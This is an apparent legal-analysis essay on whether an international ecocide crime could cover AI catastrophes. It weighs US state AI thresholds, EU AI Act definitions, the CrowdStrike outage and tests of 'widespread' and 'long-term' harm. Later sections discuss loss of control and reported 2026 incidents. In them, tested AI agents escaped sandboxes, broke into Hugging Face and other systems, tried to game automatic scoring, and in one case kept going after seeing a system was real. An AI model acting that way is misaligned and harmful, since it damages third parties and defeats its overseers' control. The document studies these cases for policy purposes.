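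**a foreseeable and material risk of [(more than 50 people killed or seriously injured OR more than $1 billion in property damage) AND (weapons help OR unsupervised crime OR evading control)], in a single incident**

A model that evades control is therefore not a catastrophic risk under these laws unless people expect it to cause harm on that scale.

The pathogen case meets the definition easily. The attack killed 800 times as many people as the threshold requires, and the model gave decisive help with a biological weapon. The developer's best defence would be an exclusion for information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

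These laws measure only the amount of harm, not how far it spreads or how long it lasts. A drafter could use their figures to define "severe" in the ecocide test, but would need separate criteria for "widespread" and "long-term".

Earlier drafts suggest that 50 has no special significance. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a 2025 version of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 people, but by September it described the threshold as more than 50. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that the original New York bill set its threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, also uses 100. It is hard to think of a principle that would favour one number over the other.

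### Why these figures do not suit an international crime

The state thresholds are low because crossing them has modest consequences. A developer has to assess catastrophic risks, publish its safety plans and report serious incidents. In New York, it breaks the law if it fails to publish or report, makes false statements or ignores its own safety framework. The attorney general can then seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same maximum penalties for Illinois. Developers are penalized for breaching these duties, and causing deaths is not itself a violation.

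A low threshold makes sense for duties like these because treating a harmless model as dangerous creates some unnecessary paperwork, while a mistaken conviction at the ICC would send someone to prison as one of the world's worst criminals.

The state laws also exclude ordinary accidents by requiring a particular kind of model behaviour. Without that requirement, a threshold of 50 would cover mine explosions, ferry sinkings and factory fires that kill more than 50 people. Investigators of such disasters often find that the owners broke safety rules and ignored warnings. If deaths counted as environmental damage and 50 were enough to be severe, an owner who knew that such a disaster was likely could face trial in The Hague, provided the harm was also widespread or long-term. National courts already deal with these cases, and few people would describe them as crimes against the whole international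 community.

The property figure is even less suitable, because a crime based on it would treat some purely commercial disasters as equivalent to mass killing. A billion dollars, though a large sum for a company, is small for a national economy, and "property" in these laws includes intangible property. New York's act has to exclude falls in share value, since a large company can lose more than a billion dollars in market value in an hour.

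### Numbers against open standards

A much higher threshold, such as 10,000 deaths, would exclude the accidents. It would also show more clearly than "grave impacts on human life" which outcomes count. This would especially help developers who have to make decisions before any court has interpreted that phrase. But developers would still have to estimate whether releasing a model was likely to cause 10,000 deaths, which is usually harder than knowing which outcomes count.

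Any numerical threshold for deaths would also treat similar cases differently. Two developers might be equally reckless, with one attack likely to kill 9,900 people and the other 10,100 because the second city has fewer hospital beds. Some arbitrariness of this kind is acceptable in criminal law, as with speed limits, but here the cut-off would determine whether a developer had committed an international crime.

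The state laws' cut-offs can miss harm that builds up because they apply to a single incident. If a group used a model in ten attacks that killed 40 people each, none of the attacks would cross the threshold. The Panel avoided this problem by allowing a prosecutor to combine several acts. The ICC Forum comment notes that Gillett's proposed definition goes further by letting a court assess the harm from all the conduct together. A fixed number would also miss the island of 1,000 people, unless the drafters added a percentage as an alternative.

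The most serious problem with a numerical threshold arises when deaths have to be predicted. Suppose experts estimated, before a model's release, that an attack using it would kill between 2,000 and 60,000 people. With a threshold of 10,000, much of the trial would be about how likely the higher estimates were, and a defence lawyer could call epidemiologists to argue for the lower ones. The threshold would make this case harder to prove, although it was meant to make the law more certain. With an open standard, every figure in the range would probably count as grave, so the dispute would hardly matter. A threshold of 50 would also avoid the dispute, but it would be far too low.

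The corresponding weakness of an open standard is uncertainty at the bottom of the range. If the experts had predicted between 100 and 800 deaths, nobody could be sure whether the release was criminal. Strict construction would protect the developer from conviction in a doubtful case, but it would not prevent an investigation. The comment is right that people might learn where the line is only after an investigation has begun.

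Even so, the comment rejects fixed numbers, agreeing with the Panel that they could exclude harm that plainly deserves international attention, such as the collapse of a small but ecologically vital habitat. The Panel and one of its sharpest critics therefore both prefer a qualitative test of severity. The case of mass deaths supports this preference, because an open standard would work well for the gravest AI disasters, and most of the uncertainty would concern smaller ones that national courts could try.

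### Examples as a middle way

Drafters can make an open standard clearer without using a cut-off. Killean prefers a general definition with examples. This would give potential defendants some guidance, and its residual category would cover new kinds of harm that a list alone would miss.

An example in the text could indicate how severe the harm must be. If the text mentioned "acts likely to kill thousands of people", a judge could infer that 40 deaths were too few, yet still decide that the destruction of an island community was just as grave. The ICC Forum comment similarly proposes listing acts and adding a clause to cover others of comparable nature and gravity, as in the article on crimes against humanity.

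The comment would also delete the "wanton" requirement and rely on the prosecutor and the court to screen out minor cases under the Rome Statute's existing gravity rules. This is hard to reconcile with its criticism of selective enforcement, because it would replace a test in the definition with official discretion. Killean would keep a test of wrongfulness but suggests that some harms, such as the extinction of a species, might be criminal regardless of the expected benefits. If the crime protected people, mass death would be an obvious addition. A developer in the pathogen case could not then argue that the model's value to medicine or business outweighed the likely deaths.

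However, listing examples can narrow a crime as well as clarify it. The comment cites a draft by the Promise Institute, a human rights centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose list includes destroying habitats, polluting air, water or soil, trafficking in hazardous waste and taking protected species. An epidemic that spreads from person to person bears little resemblance to these acts, so a judge might conclude that the residual category does not cover it. A list written for mines and oil spills could make the crime less likely to cover AI disasters than it is under the present general wording.

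States that wanted to include them would have to add an AI example. The American laws would be useful for that, but their three model behaviours would help more than their figures, because a developer can check before release whether a model gives expert help with biological weapons but cannot know whether an eventual attack would kill 49 people or 51. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they test models for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

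## "Widespread" harm and the disruption of societies

Severe damage must also be widespread or long-term. All 40,000 deaths in the pathogen case happen in one city, which might seem too small an area for the damage to count as widespread. The outage case is too brief to be long-term, so it meets the test only if its damage is widespread.

### Four routes to "widespread"

Under the 2021 definition, damage is widespread if any one of these is true:

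- It extends beyond a limited geographic area.
- It crosses state boundaries.
- An entire ecosystem or species suffers it.
- A large number of human beings suffer it.

Under the earlier treaties, "widespread" depended only on area. The Committee on Disarmament read the word in ENMOD as several hundred square kilometres, and the background materials to Additional Protocol I refer to thousands. The city of Paris covers about 105 square kilometres, so poisoning all of it would have met neither threshold. The Panel dropped these figures partly because of cases like this.

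The other routes have different origins. According to the Stop Ecocide Foundation's commentary, the border route reflects a principle of international law that states should prevent significant harm to other states. The Panel took the people route from the ICC's reading of "widespread" in crimes against humanity, citing a 2008 decision on an arrest warrant for the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. In that crime, the word describes an attack on civilians, and the judges measured it by the number of victims. The Panel applied the same measure to damage and extended it to ecosystems and species.

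If a court accepted that the deaths in the pathogen case were damage to the environment, the damage would count as widespread because of the number of people harmed. The 40,000 deaths are well above the thousands of victims the Panel had in mind.

Human extinction fits the wording of the species route, since humans are a species. It is less clear whether that route covers a disaster that kills nine people in ten. "Entire" could mean every member of the species, or the species as a unit, which suffers when its population collapses. The second meaning makes more sense for wildlife, because under the first a prosecution could fail because a few animals survived. For humans the choice has little practical effect, as any disaster on that scale would also cross borders and harm a large number of people.

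Meeting the species route would not be enough to make human extinction ecocide. On the consequence reading, a virus that spread between people and threatened to kill everyone would fall outside the crime unless the prosecutor could point to environmental damage, such as fallout from abandoned nuclear reactors.

### When harm travels through networks

When river pollution or smoke crosses a border, that is some evidence that the damage is large. Crossing a border is very little evidence of large damage from software, because nearly every serious software failure affects people in more than one country. Customers in fifty countries may install the same update within an hour, and an AI agent can run on rented servers almost anywhere.

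The test requires harm to be severe and either widespread or long-term. If almost every digital failure counts as widespread, then proving severity would nearly always be enough to meet the test.

A defence lawyer might reply that only the software crosses the border in these cases, because a faulty update causes separate damage in each country, whereas a polluted river carries damage from one country into the next. Strict construction gives this reading some support, but it would rarely help the accused, because computer failures in fifty countries still extend beyond a limited geographic area.

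A better way to keep "widespread" meaningful is to require the same damage to be both severe and widespread. Suppose AI agents disable a hospital's equipment and 200 patients die, while the same fault slows a few websites abroad. The severe damage has stayed in one country, and only a trivial effect has crossed the border. The same rule would apply when damage is called widespread because of the number of people affected, so a hundred grave injuries and a million minor inconveniences would not together count as severe and widespread damage.

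The article's wording fits this approach because it defines both terms as descriptions of "damage". The principle behind the border route fits too, since it concerns *significant* harm to other states. A prosecutor could argue that the hospital deaths and the slow websites are parts of one event, so a court should assess them together. That argument is too broad, because it would make almost any fatal computer failure widespread.

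In the runaway-agents case, the agents are running in many countries, but the location of the servers doesn't show where any damage will occur. If the agents were likely to contaminate only one town's water supply, the harm would not count as crossing state borders merely because some agents were running abroad.

### The CrowdStrike failure as a measure of scale

On 19 July 2024 an update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed Windows computers around the world. AI did not cause the failure, but figures from the failure show how far a single software fault can spread.

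CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a file that specifies what suspicious behaviour the company's security program should look for. The new file made the program check a twenty-first piece of data when it had received only twenty, so the program read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. The company describes files of this type as separate from its AI detection tools.

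The faulty update was live for 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected about 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Withdrawing the update did not fix the computers that had already crashed, so technicians had to repair each one by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the failure, about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online.

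The usual estimate of the CrowdStrike outage's cost, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Parametrix sells insurance against such outages and published its estimate five days after the failure. The figure covers only direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Healthcare companies bore $1.94 billion of the total and banks $1.15 billion.

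Estimates for individual companies are also uncertain. Parametrix estimated the combined loss of six airlines at about $860 million, but two weeks later Delta Air Lines (2024) claimed in a regulatory filing that its own damages were at least $500 million, after 7,000 cancelled flights. Delta was seeking damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, so it had a reason to estimate high. Schlangenstein (2024) reports that most of Delta's lost revenue was refunds and compensation to customers.

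The effect on hospitals matters more for a test of severity. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that scans of internet-facing systems at 2,232 American hospitals detected disruptions at 759 of them. The researchers classed 239 of the failed services as patient-facing, including systems for fetal monitoring and for viewing scans. Most of the hospitals whose recovery they timed recovered within six hours, but 43 took more than 48 hours. The study measured only whether hospital systems responded, so it cannot show whether patients were harmed or died.

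If failures of computer services counted as damage, the CrowdStrike failure would meet every criterion for "widespread" except the one for ecosystems and species. Yet hardly anyone would call it an international crime. The 2021 definition excludes it because it did not damage the environment and there is no sign that anyone at the company knew a crash was likely. On the available evidence, the harm was probably not "very serious" either. On the same-damage approach, it would also not count as both severe and widespread, because the people known to have suffered in large numbers were mostly stranded travellers and customers.

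### The outage case

Under the consequence reading, the three-week loss of payments, electricity and hospital records in the outage case is not ecocide. But suppose states rewrote the crime to protect essential services as well as the environment, without changing the harm test.

The damage would clearly be widespread, since it would cover several countries and affect millions of people. Severity would need more argument. In 2024, the hospital groups whose systems Tully and colleagues found unresponsive had a median downtime of 5.1 hours, and a three-week outage would last about a hundred times as long. Hospitals also still had electricity in 2024. Without it, water pumps stop, medicines spoil and people who rely on ventilators at home are in immediate danger. A court would have little difficulty finding a grave impact on human life, and enough people would be in danger for that impact to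 be widespread too.

The result would be less certain if the agents stopped only card payments. Many people could use cash or borrow from relatives for a few days, but after three weeks some households could not buy food, and small businesses would have closed. The prosecutor might have to rely on the phrase "economic resources", and the defence would argue that people had only lost access to their money temporarily. That argument is weak, because the definition of "severe" covers "disruption" as well as harm.

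Duration therefore matters even though the damage is not long-term. The CrowdStrike failure and the outage case both interrupt services that later return, but an interruption becomes much more dangerous when fuel, medicine and savings run out. The Panel made severity and duration separate terms, which suits a chemical spill that can wipe out a river's wildlife in an afternoon. But when essential services fail, a court could not judge severity without asking how long people had to manage without them.

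### How the European Union defines the same kinds of harm

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, directly addresses harm to infrastructure and society. Its three relevant definitions are in the European Commission's *Article 3*.

| Term | What it covers | How the spread of harm counts |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | It does not |
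| Widespread infringement | A breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests | Harm in at least two member states besides the one where the act or the company is based, or the same practice by one operator in at least three |
| Systemic risk | A risk from the most capable general-purpose models with a significant impact on the EU market, through their reach or through negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or "the society as a whole" | The effects must be able to spread at scale |

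For infrastructure, the definition of a serious incident requires disruption that is both serious and irreversible. This resembles the ecocide test's "severe and long-term" damage, but the definition has no equivalent of "severe and widespread" damage. The outage would not meet the infrastructure requirement, because everything is restored after three weeks. But a single death would make the outage a serious incident under the first heading, even if the AI system caused the death only indirectly.

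The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets a low standard for "serious" and a high one for "irreversible". Disruption of social and economic activities can be serious, but to decide whether it is also irreversible, a company should consider, for example, whether physical infrastructure needs rebuilding or whether patient files or financial records are beyond recovery. If the agents in the outage case had destroyed the hospital records instead of blocking access to them, the infrastructure heading would probably apply.

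"Systemic risk" is much broader. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the same EU law, gives examples including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content. This definition would easily cover the outage case. It might also cover a popular model that made political debate somewhat worse, because the law does not specify what counts as a negative effect on society as a whole.

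As with the American state laws, such breadth suits a duty on companies better than it would suit a crime. Even an incident that meets the narrower definition of a serious incident only triggers a duty to report. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, that duty will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on their type.

### Harm without physical damage

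AI could also disrupt a society without stopping any service. It might manipulate millions of voters, fill the internet with so many convincing fakes that people stop believing accurate news, or put a large share of workers out of a job within a year. All three could count as widespread because of the number of people affected. None would be ecocide on the consequence reading, so the 2021 definition could cover them only if a court accepted the stand-alone reading and found a grave impact on "cultural or economic resources".

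| Harm | Is a cultural or economic resource affected? | Closest EU wording |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of bank records | Yes, economic | Loss of essential records |
| Erasure of a national archive | Yes, cultural in the ordinary sense | Harm to property of cultural or historical significance |
| Mass manipulation of voters | No | Negative effects on democratic processes |
| Loss of trust in information | No, unless it leads to something like a bank run | Dissemination of false content |
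| Sudden mass unemployment | Doubtful | Negative effects on economic security |

The digital archive is the clearest cultural example, but the stand-alone reading that covers it departs far from the Panel's purpose. The Panel meant to recognise the cultural value of nature, and a digital archive is not an element of the environment, however much a nation values it.

Neither an election nor trust is a resource in the ordinary sense. A prosecutor could argue that an economy depends on both, but this is reasoning by analogy, which Article 22(2) forbids. Loss of trust would also be hard to prove, because it has no obvious starting date and politicians, newspapers and social media companies may all have contributed to it. If fake reports of a bank's collapse caused a real one, the prosecutor could charge the destruction of people's savings without having to prove a general decline in trust.

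Unemployment is the hardest of the five to classify. If AI systems replaced two million office workers in a year, the offices, machines and skills would still exist, and the economy might produce more than before. The workers' loss of their livelihoods would be grave, but "economic resources" more naturally means assets than a person's prospects of earning a wage. The European Commission's draft guidance mentions livelihoods as one measure of how serious a loss of property is. On that approach, a fisherman whose boat sinks has suffered harm to property that also threatens his livelihood, while a clerk whose employer replaces him with cheaper software has not lost any property.

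### Keeping ordinary economic change out

New technology has often put people out of work, so a crime that covered mass unemployment would need to distinguish an AI catastrophe from ordinary competition. The Panel faced a similar problem with roads and housing, and dealt with it by requiring that acts be unlawful or wanton.

That requirement works less well for jobs. Selling software that replaces clerks is generally lawful, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the cost-benefit test for wanton acts. A court applying that test to a dam weighs harm to a river against electricity for people, but with automation much of the benefit and the harm is the same money, because employers save the wages that workers lose. Judges would have to decide whether a country was better off with cheaper services and fewer jobs, which is a political decision for voters and governments.

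One solution is to drop "wanton" for harm to society and punish only unlawful acts. This would protect ordinary business and cover the manipulation of voters only when it involves methods such as fraud or tampering with vote counts. But the Panel's "unlawful" includes breaches of national law, so a government could ban "undermining public trust" and then describe an opposition party's online campaign as an unlawful act that harmed millions. For harm to society, the crime would therefore have to require conduct that is unlawful under international law or in most legal systems.

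Another approach is to protect essential services and leave out economic value. The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from an earlier EU directive, which covers whatever is "necessary for the provision of an essential service". A crime defined this way could apply when people lose access to electricity, water, healthcare or payments, but not when they lose jobs or their shares fall in price. It would also exclude manipulation and loss of trust, which some people consider worse dangers than a three-week power cut. This exclusion is a significant drawback but a reasonable one, because courts have no reliable way to separate criminal persuasion on a mass scale from politics and advertising.

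Critics already think "widespread" covers too much. ICC Forum's comment objects that the definition doesn't explain what makes damage an international matter, because harm within one country can qualify. Its example is again the Nam Theun 2 dam, which eroded riverbanks at villages far downstream and altered fish migration, possibly over hundreds of kilometres. The comment asks how far such effects must travel to justify a criminal investigation. Digital harm, by contrast, crosses borders so easily that crossing one does little to show that the harm deserves an international court's attention.

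A test for "widespread" harm could require that a large number of people lose an essential service for long enough to put their lives or health at risk. This would be more effective than counting countries, as the EU does for widespread infringements. The outage case would meet the requirement. On the evidence so far, the CrowdStrike failure would not, although it disrupted dozens of countries and would pass a threshold of three or even ten.

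Some governments might still object, because they cut off internet access during protests and elections. If the definition of the crime listed communications among the essential services, officials who ordered a long shutdown could face the same charge as a reckless AI developer.

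## "Long-term" harm and loss of human control over AI

Severe damage that stays in one place can still meet the harm test if it is long-term. Duration matters most in the runaway-agents case, where nobody has died and every service still works, but people may never be able to shut the agents down.

### How long is long-term?

Under the 2021 definition, damage is long-term if it is irreversible or if it "cannot be redressed through natural recovery within a reasonable period of time". The Panel set no number of years. It rejected both ENMOD's measure of several months or a season and Additional Protocol I's measure of decades. Under the Stop Ecocide Foundation's commentary, what counts as a reasonable period depends on the circumstances. If a coastline needed five years to recover from an oil spill, the damage would meet ENMOD's measure but not Additional Protocol I's, and a court applying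 the Panel's wording could decide either way.

The Panel points out that a prosecution can begin before the reasonable period for recovery has passed. This fits an endangerment offence, because the test is how long the damage was likely to last, judged at the time the accused acted. But much of the evidence in an early prosecution will be forecasts, and the ICC Forum comment objects that these depend on ecological models whose results experts dispute.

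The comment also criticises the word "irreversible". Ecosystems can recover over centuries, so very little damage to nature is irreversible in the strict sense. If the word means "not within a human lifetime", it adds nothing to the phrase about a reasonable period. This criticism of the drafting is fair but slightly overstated, because the extinction of a species is irreversible even in the strict sense.

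### Why the term fails for deaths and machines

When people die, the trouble with "irreversible" is that it covers too much. On the biosphere reading, every killing would be long-term damage, because every death is irreversible. In the symbols used earlier, the harm test is S ∧ (W ∨ L). For deaths, L is always true, so the bracket is always true and only severity is left:

**S ∧ (W ∨ L) = S**

The Panel wanted severity to be necessary but not sufficient. For deaths, it would be both.

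Ecologists avoid this problem with animals by looking at populations. If a herring stock returns to its old size within three years, they don't call the loss irreversible, even though the fish that died are gone. By the same reasoning, the harm in the pathogen case would not be long-term, because a city of five million could make up for 40,000 deaths through births and migration within a few years. "Long-term" would then exclude some harms, but only by treating people as replaceable, and a judge seems unlikely to accept that new arrivals redress a bereaved family's loss.

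The consequence reading avoids the difficulty because it requires the damage to the environment to last. The damage would be long-term if anthrax spores stayed in the city's soil for decades, but not if a poison killed the same number of people and was gone from the reservoir within a week, even though the deaths would be permanent.

The definition's phrase "natural recovery" does not suit machines and institutions. A forest can regrow without help, but a broken computer stays broken until somebody fixes it. Read literally, the definition therefore makes all damage to man-made things long-term. That would include the computers that crashed in the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, although technicians had nearly all of them working again within ten days.

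A defence lawyer would argue that "natural recovery" can apply only to nature, so damage to a machine is long-term only if it is irreversible. Strict construction favours this reading, but the reading excludes too much. Under it, a country that needed fifteen years to rebuild its power stations would have suffered no long-term damage, because it could eventually rebuild them.

In an environmental crime, the word "natural" probably prevents a mining company from arguing that damage to a river was short-lived because an expensive clean-up would repair it. However, only people can repair a payment system or a hospital archive.

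### A test based on repair

A crime that protected people and institutions would therefore need its own meaning of "long-term". One possible wording, which comes from no existing draft, is:

**Harm is long-term if it is likely to destroy a community, an institution or an essential service for good, or to damage it so badly that people could restore it only at extreme cost or after an unreasonably long time.**

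Because the test applies to communities, institutions and services, a death does not meet it automatically. It sorts the examples as follows.

| Example | Could people restore what was lost? | Long-term? |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike failure | Yes, almost entirely within ten days | No |
| Outage case | Yes, after three weeks | No |
| Outage that also destroys hospital and land records, with no backups | Only in part, over many years | Yes |
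| Pathogen that kills 40,000 people in a city of five million | The city and its institutions survive | No |
| Pathogen that kills 400 of an island's 1,000 people | The community may not survive | Probably |

The number of victims already makes 40,000 deaths widespread harm, so a finding that the harm is not long-term would not clear the accused, though it may seem callous. The long-term test matters more for the island, where the harm covers a small area and affects few people but may end a whole community.

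One objection is that recovery depends on wealth. A rich country might rebuild its land registry in two years and a poor one in twenty, so the same attack would be long-term harm only in the poor country. This seems right, since the poor country would suffer more. The result should not depend on politics, though. If a government could repair its electricity grid but refused to, the developer should not be held responsible for the delay, which is why the wording refers to what people *could* restore.

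A service can also be running again but not yet secure. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a hostile AI system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and return when people relax emergency measures. Gruetzemacher would therefore judge a recovery partly by whether government continues and people keep their freedom to choose, as well as by how fast services return. On that view, a power grid that is running again has not recovered if the AI agents that attacked it are still in its systems.

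### Loss of control and existential catastrophe

The phrase "extreme cost" in the suggested test follows the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report describes loss of control as scenarios in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

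Other definitions are less demanding. The 2025 edition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses that phrase. A path that is unclear at first can become obvious within days, so whether a case meets this definition depends heavily on what people know at the time.

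The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) observe in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that such a loss need not be irreversible. If a company could not stop its chatbot for an afternoon, that might meet the EU definition. The 2026 wording would suit a crime better because it sets a minimum level of difficulty.

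The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord use "existential catastrophe" to mean the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Human extinction is the obvious example, but a permanent tyranny could also qualify. Loss of control concerns particular AI systems rather than humanity's whole future, so it can happen without an existential catastrophe, and the reverse is also possible.

| Outcome | Loss of control? | Existential catastrophe? |
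|---|---|---|
| Engineers stop escaped agents within days at modest cost | No | No |
| Governments stop agents only by shutting down power and networks for months | Yes, extremely costly to reverse | No, if society recovers |
| Nobody can ever remove the agents, but they do little | Yes, impossible to reverse | No |
| Agents permanently take over humanity's important decisions | Yes, impossible to reverse | Yes, on most views of humanity's potential |
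| A war that people start and fight themselves ends civilisation for good | No | Yes |

Gruetzemacher also notes that a permanent loss of control need not lead to extinction or catastrophe, though it would probably lock in a worse future. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues are more pessimistic in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but describe humanity's permanent disempowerment as a "greater and more irreversible risk" that could plausibly end in extinction.

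"More irreversible" is loose wording, since the deaths in a war are permanent too. But survivors of a war can still rebuild their cities and change their laws, which a permanently disempowered humanity could not do. An existential catastrophe would meet the suggested test for long-term harm for the same reason. Loss of control would meet the test only if people were also likely to lose a community, an institution or an essential service.

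### Whether losing control is a harm or only a danger

Losing control over AI is not in itself damage to the environment on any reading of the 2021 definition. States that wrote a new crime could decide otherwise, and there are serious arguments for and against doing so.

People want control over AI systems mainly to prevent other harms. If uncontrolled agents ran for decades without hurting anyone, it would be hard to say what the damage was. Treating loss of control as damage would also stretch ecocide, which already punishes people for creating a danger, a long way. If losing control is itself only a danger, the new crime would punish people for creating a danger of a danger. A developer could go to prison even if no agent had escaped and an escaped agent might have been harmless. National laws do punish some remote dangers, such as keeping explosives at home, but the ICC exists for much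 graver crimes.

However, the law often treats a loss of power over one's own affairs as a harm, even when nobody is hurt. A kidnapper who feeds the victim well still takes away their freedom. The Rome Statute's crime of aggression can cover a military occupation "however temporary", and such an occupation need not kill anyone. If AI systems took over a country's government, its citizens would lose something important even if the systems ran the country well.

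Another reason to count loss of control as damage is the harm that regaining it could cause. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, the most drastic response to a hostile AI system is to shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity, and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. People who depend on medical equipment at home could die in such a shutdown. The developer would have a weak defence in saying that the government chose to cut the power, because the developer's own system created the emergency.

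The comparison with occupation works only when AI systems have gained power over people or over something people depend on. Agents that copy themselves between rented servers are beyond human control, but they don't govern anyone. It therefore makes sense to treat loss of control over AI systems as a danger, and loss of control over a government, an army or an essential service as damage. If agents locked the operators out of a power grid, the damage would have begun even if the grid still supplied power.

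This distinction would also cover a slow loss of control. Gruetzemacher includes cases in which people depend on AI systems for so long that they lose important skills or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. A society in that position could be as badly stuck as one attacked by hostile agents. But the dependence would result from millions of decisions by companies, governments and customers, so a prosecutor would struggle to find one person whose acts caused it.

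### The runaway-agents case

This case meets the 2026 definition of loss of control because nobody can shut the agents down. A charge of ecocide would still depend on likely damage to nature. If states rewrote the crime to protect people and essential services, and used the repair test for "long-term", the outcome would depend on what the agents were likely to do.

If AI systems would only copy themselves and earn money online to pay for computing time, the charge would fail because the harm would not be severe. If they were likely to permanently lock a government out of its tax, payment and electricity systems, the harm would be severe and long-term.

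The test is difficult to apply if the agents were likely to cut off electricity repeatedly for three days at a time, because the threat would remain after each power cut ended. Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control scenarios partly by their persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The ecocide test instead measures how long the damage lasts, which can lead to a different result. Engineers may cap a leaking oil well within weeks while the coast takes decades to recover. With runaway agents, the damage might be repaired quickly each time but keep recurring.

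A prosecutor could argue that a country facing endless power cuts has permanently lost a *reliable* electricity supply. That description is sensible, but the defence would say that each cut was short, and strict construction might help them. Drafters could remove the doubt by adding harm that "keeps recurring and cannot be stopped" to the definition.

However, harm does not have to be permanent to be criminal. Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events into three degrees. *Deviation* causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, *bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and *strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction. They intend these boundaries to be approximate. A bounded event could meet the harm test as severe and widespread even if governments eventually stopped it, so a crime limited to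 permanent loss of control would miss such events.

It would be hard to prove that a loss of control was permanent. Engineers could testify that every attempt to stop the agents had failed, but not that every future attempt would fail. It would be easier to prove that regaining control was extremely costly, because witnesses could estimate the cost of closing the data centres that the agents were using.

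Predicting recovery would also be harder than for rivers and forests. Ecologists can compare a new oil spill with earlier ones, but nobody has seen a society recover from a full loss of control of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the present evidence as being about particular capabilities, not the ability to cause a full loss of control. Even so, the Panel's rule that prosecutors need not wait is more important here than in an ordinary pollution case. If people could never regain control, a court that waited for proof might no longer be able to hold a trial.

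### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) at first described the agents as looking for solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. Neither account suggests that the agents set out to cause damage.

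Wijk and his colleagues investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. They also obtained passwords and similar credentials, limited internal data and four private collections of code, and used accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents altered its public models or datasets. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

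Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The attack was also winding down because many of the agents' test runs had ended. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. The day before, agents running a different model had found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's network. This is a small real example of the problem Gruetzemacher describes, in which stopping the first agents does not remove everything they leave behind.

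OpenAI then stopped the tests and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July, it had shut down the known work involving the main model's family. On 29 July, it found and stopped another version.

Greenblatt's (2026) summary notes that the investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's repairs. The figures for harm and recovery therefore come from the two companies, and both had reasons to reassure their customers.

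### Anthropic's three breaches

On 23 July, Anthropic began checking its past tests and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected.

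IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that one model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Another published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour before it disappeared. The third stopped when it concluded that its target was genuine.

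The earliest cases dated from April, and PBS reports that two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

### Which elements the incidents met

| Element | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases |
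|---|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | No | No |
| Severe | No known deaths, injuries or loss of an essential service | Same |
| Widespread | Some effects on several services, but no severe harm to many people | Fifteen systems in one case, with no known severe harm |
| Long-term | No, apart from the copying of private data | No, apart from any exposure of private data |
| Unlawful or wanton acts | Arguable | Arguable |
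| Outside anyone's control | For several days, in practice | During the runs, in practice |
| Extremely costly or impossible to regain control | No | No |

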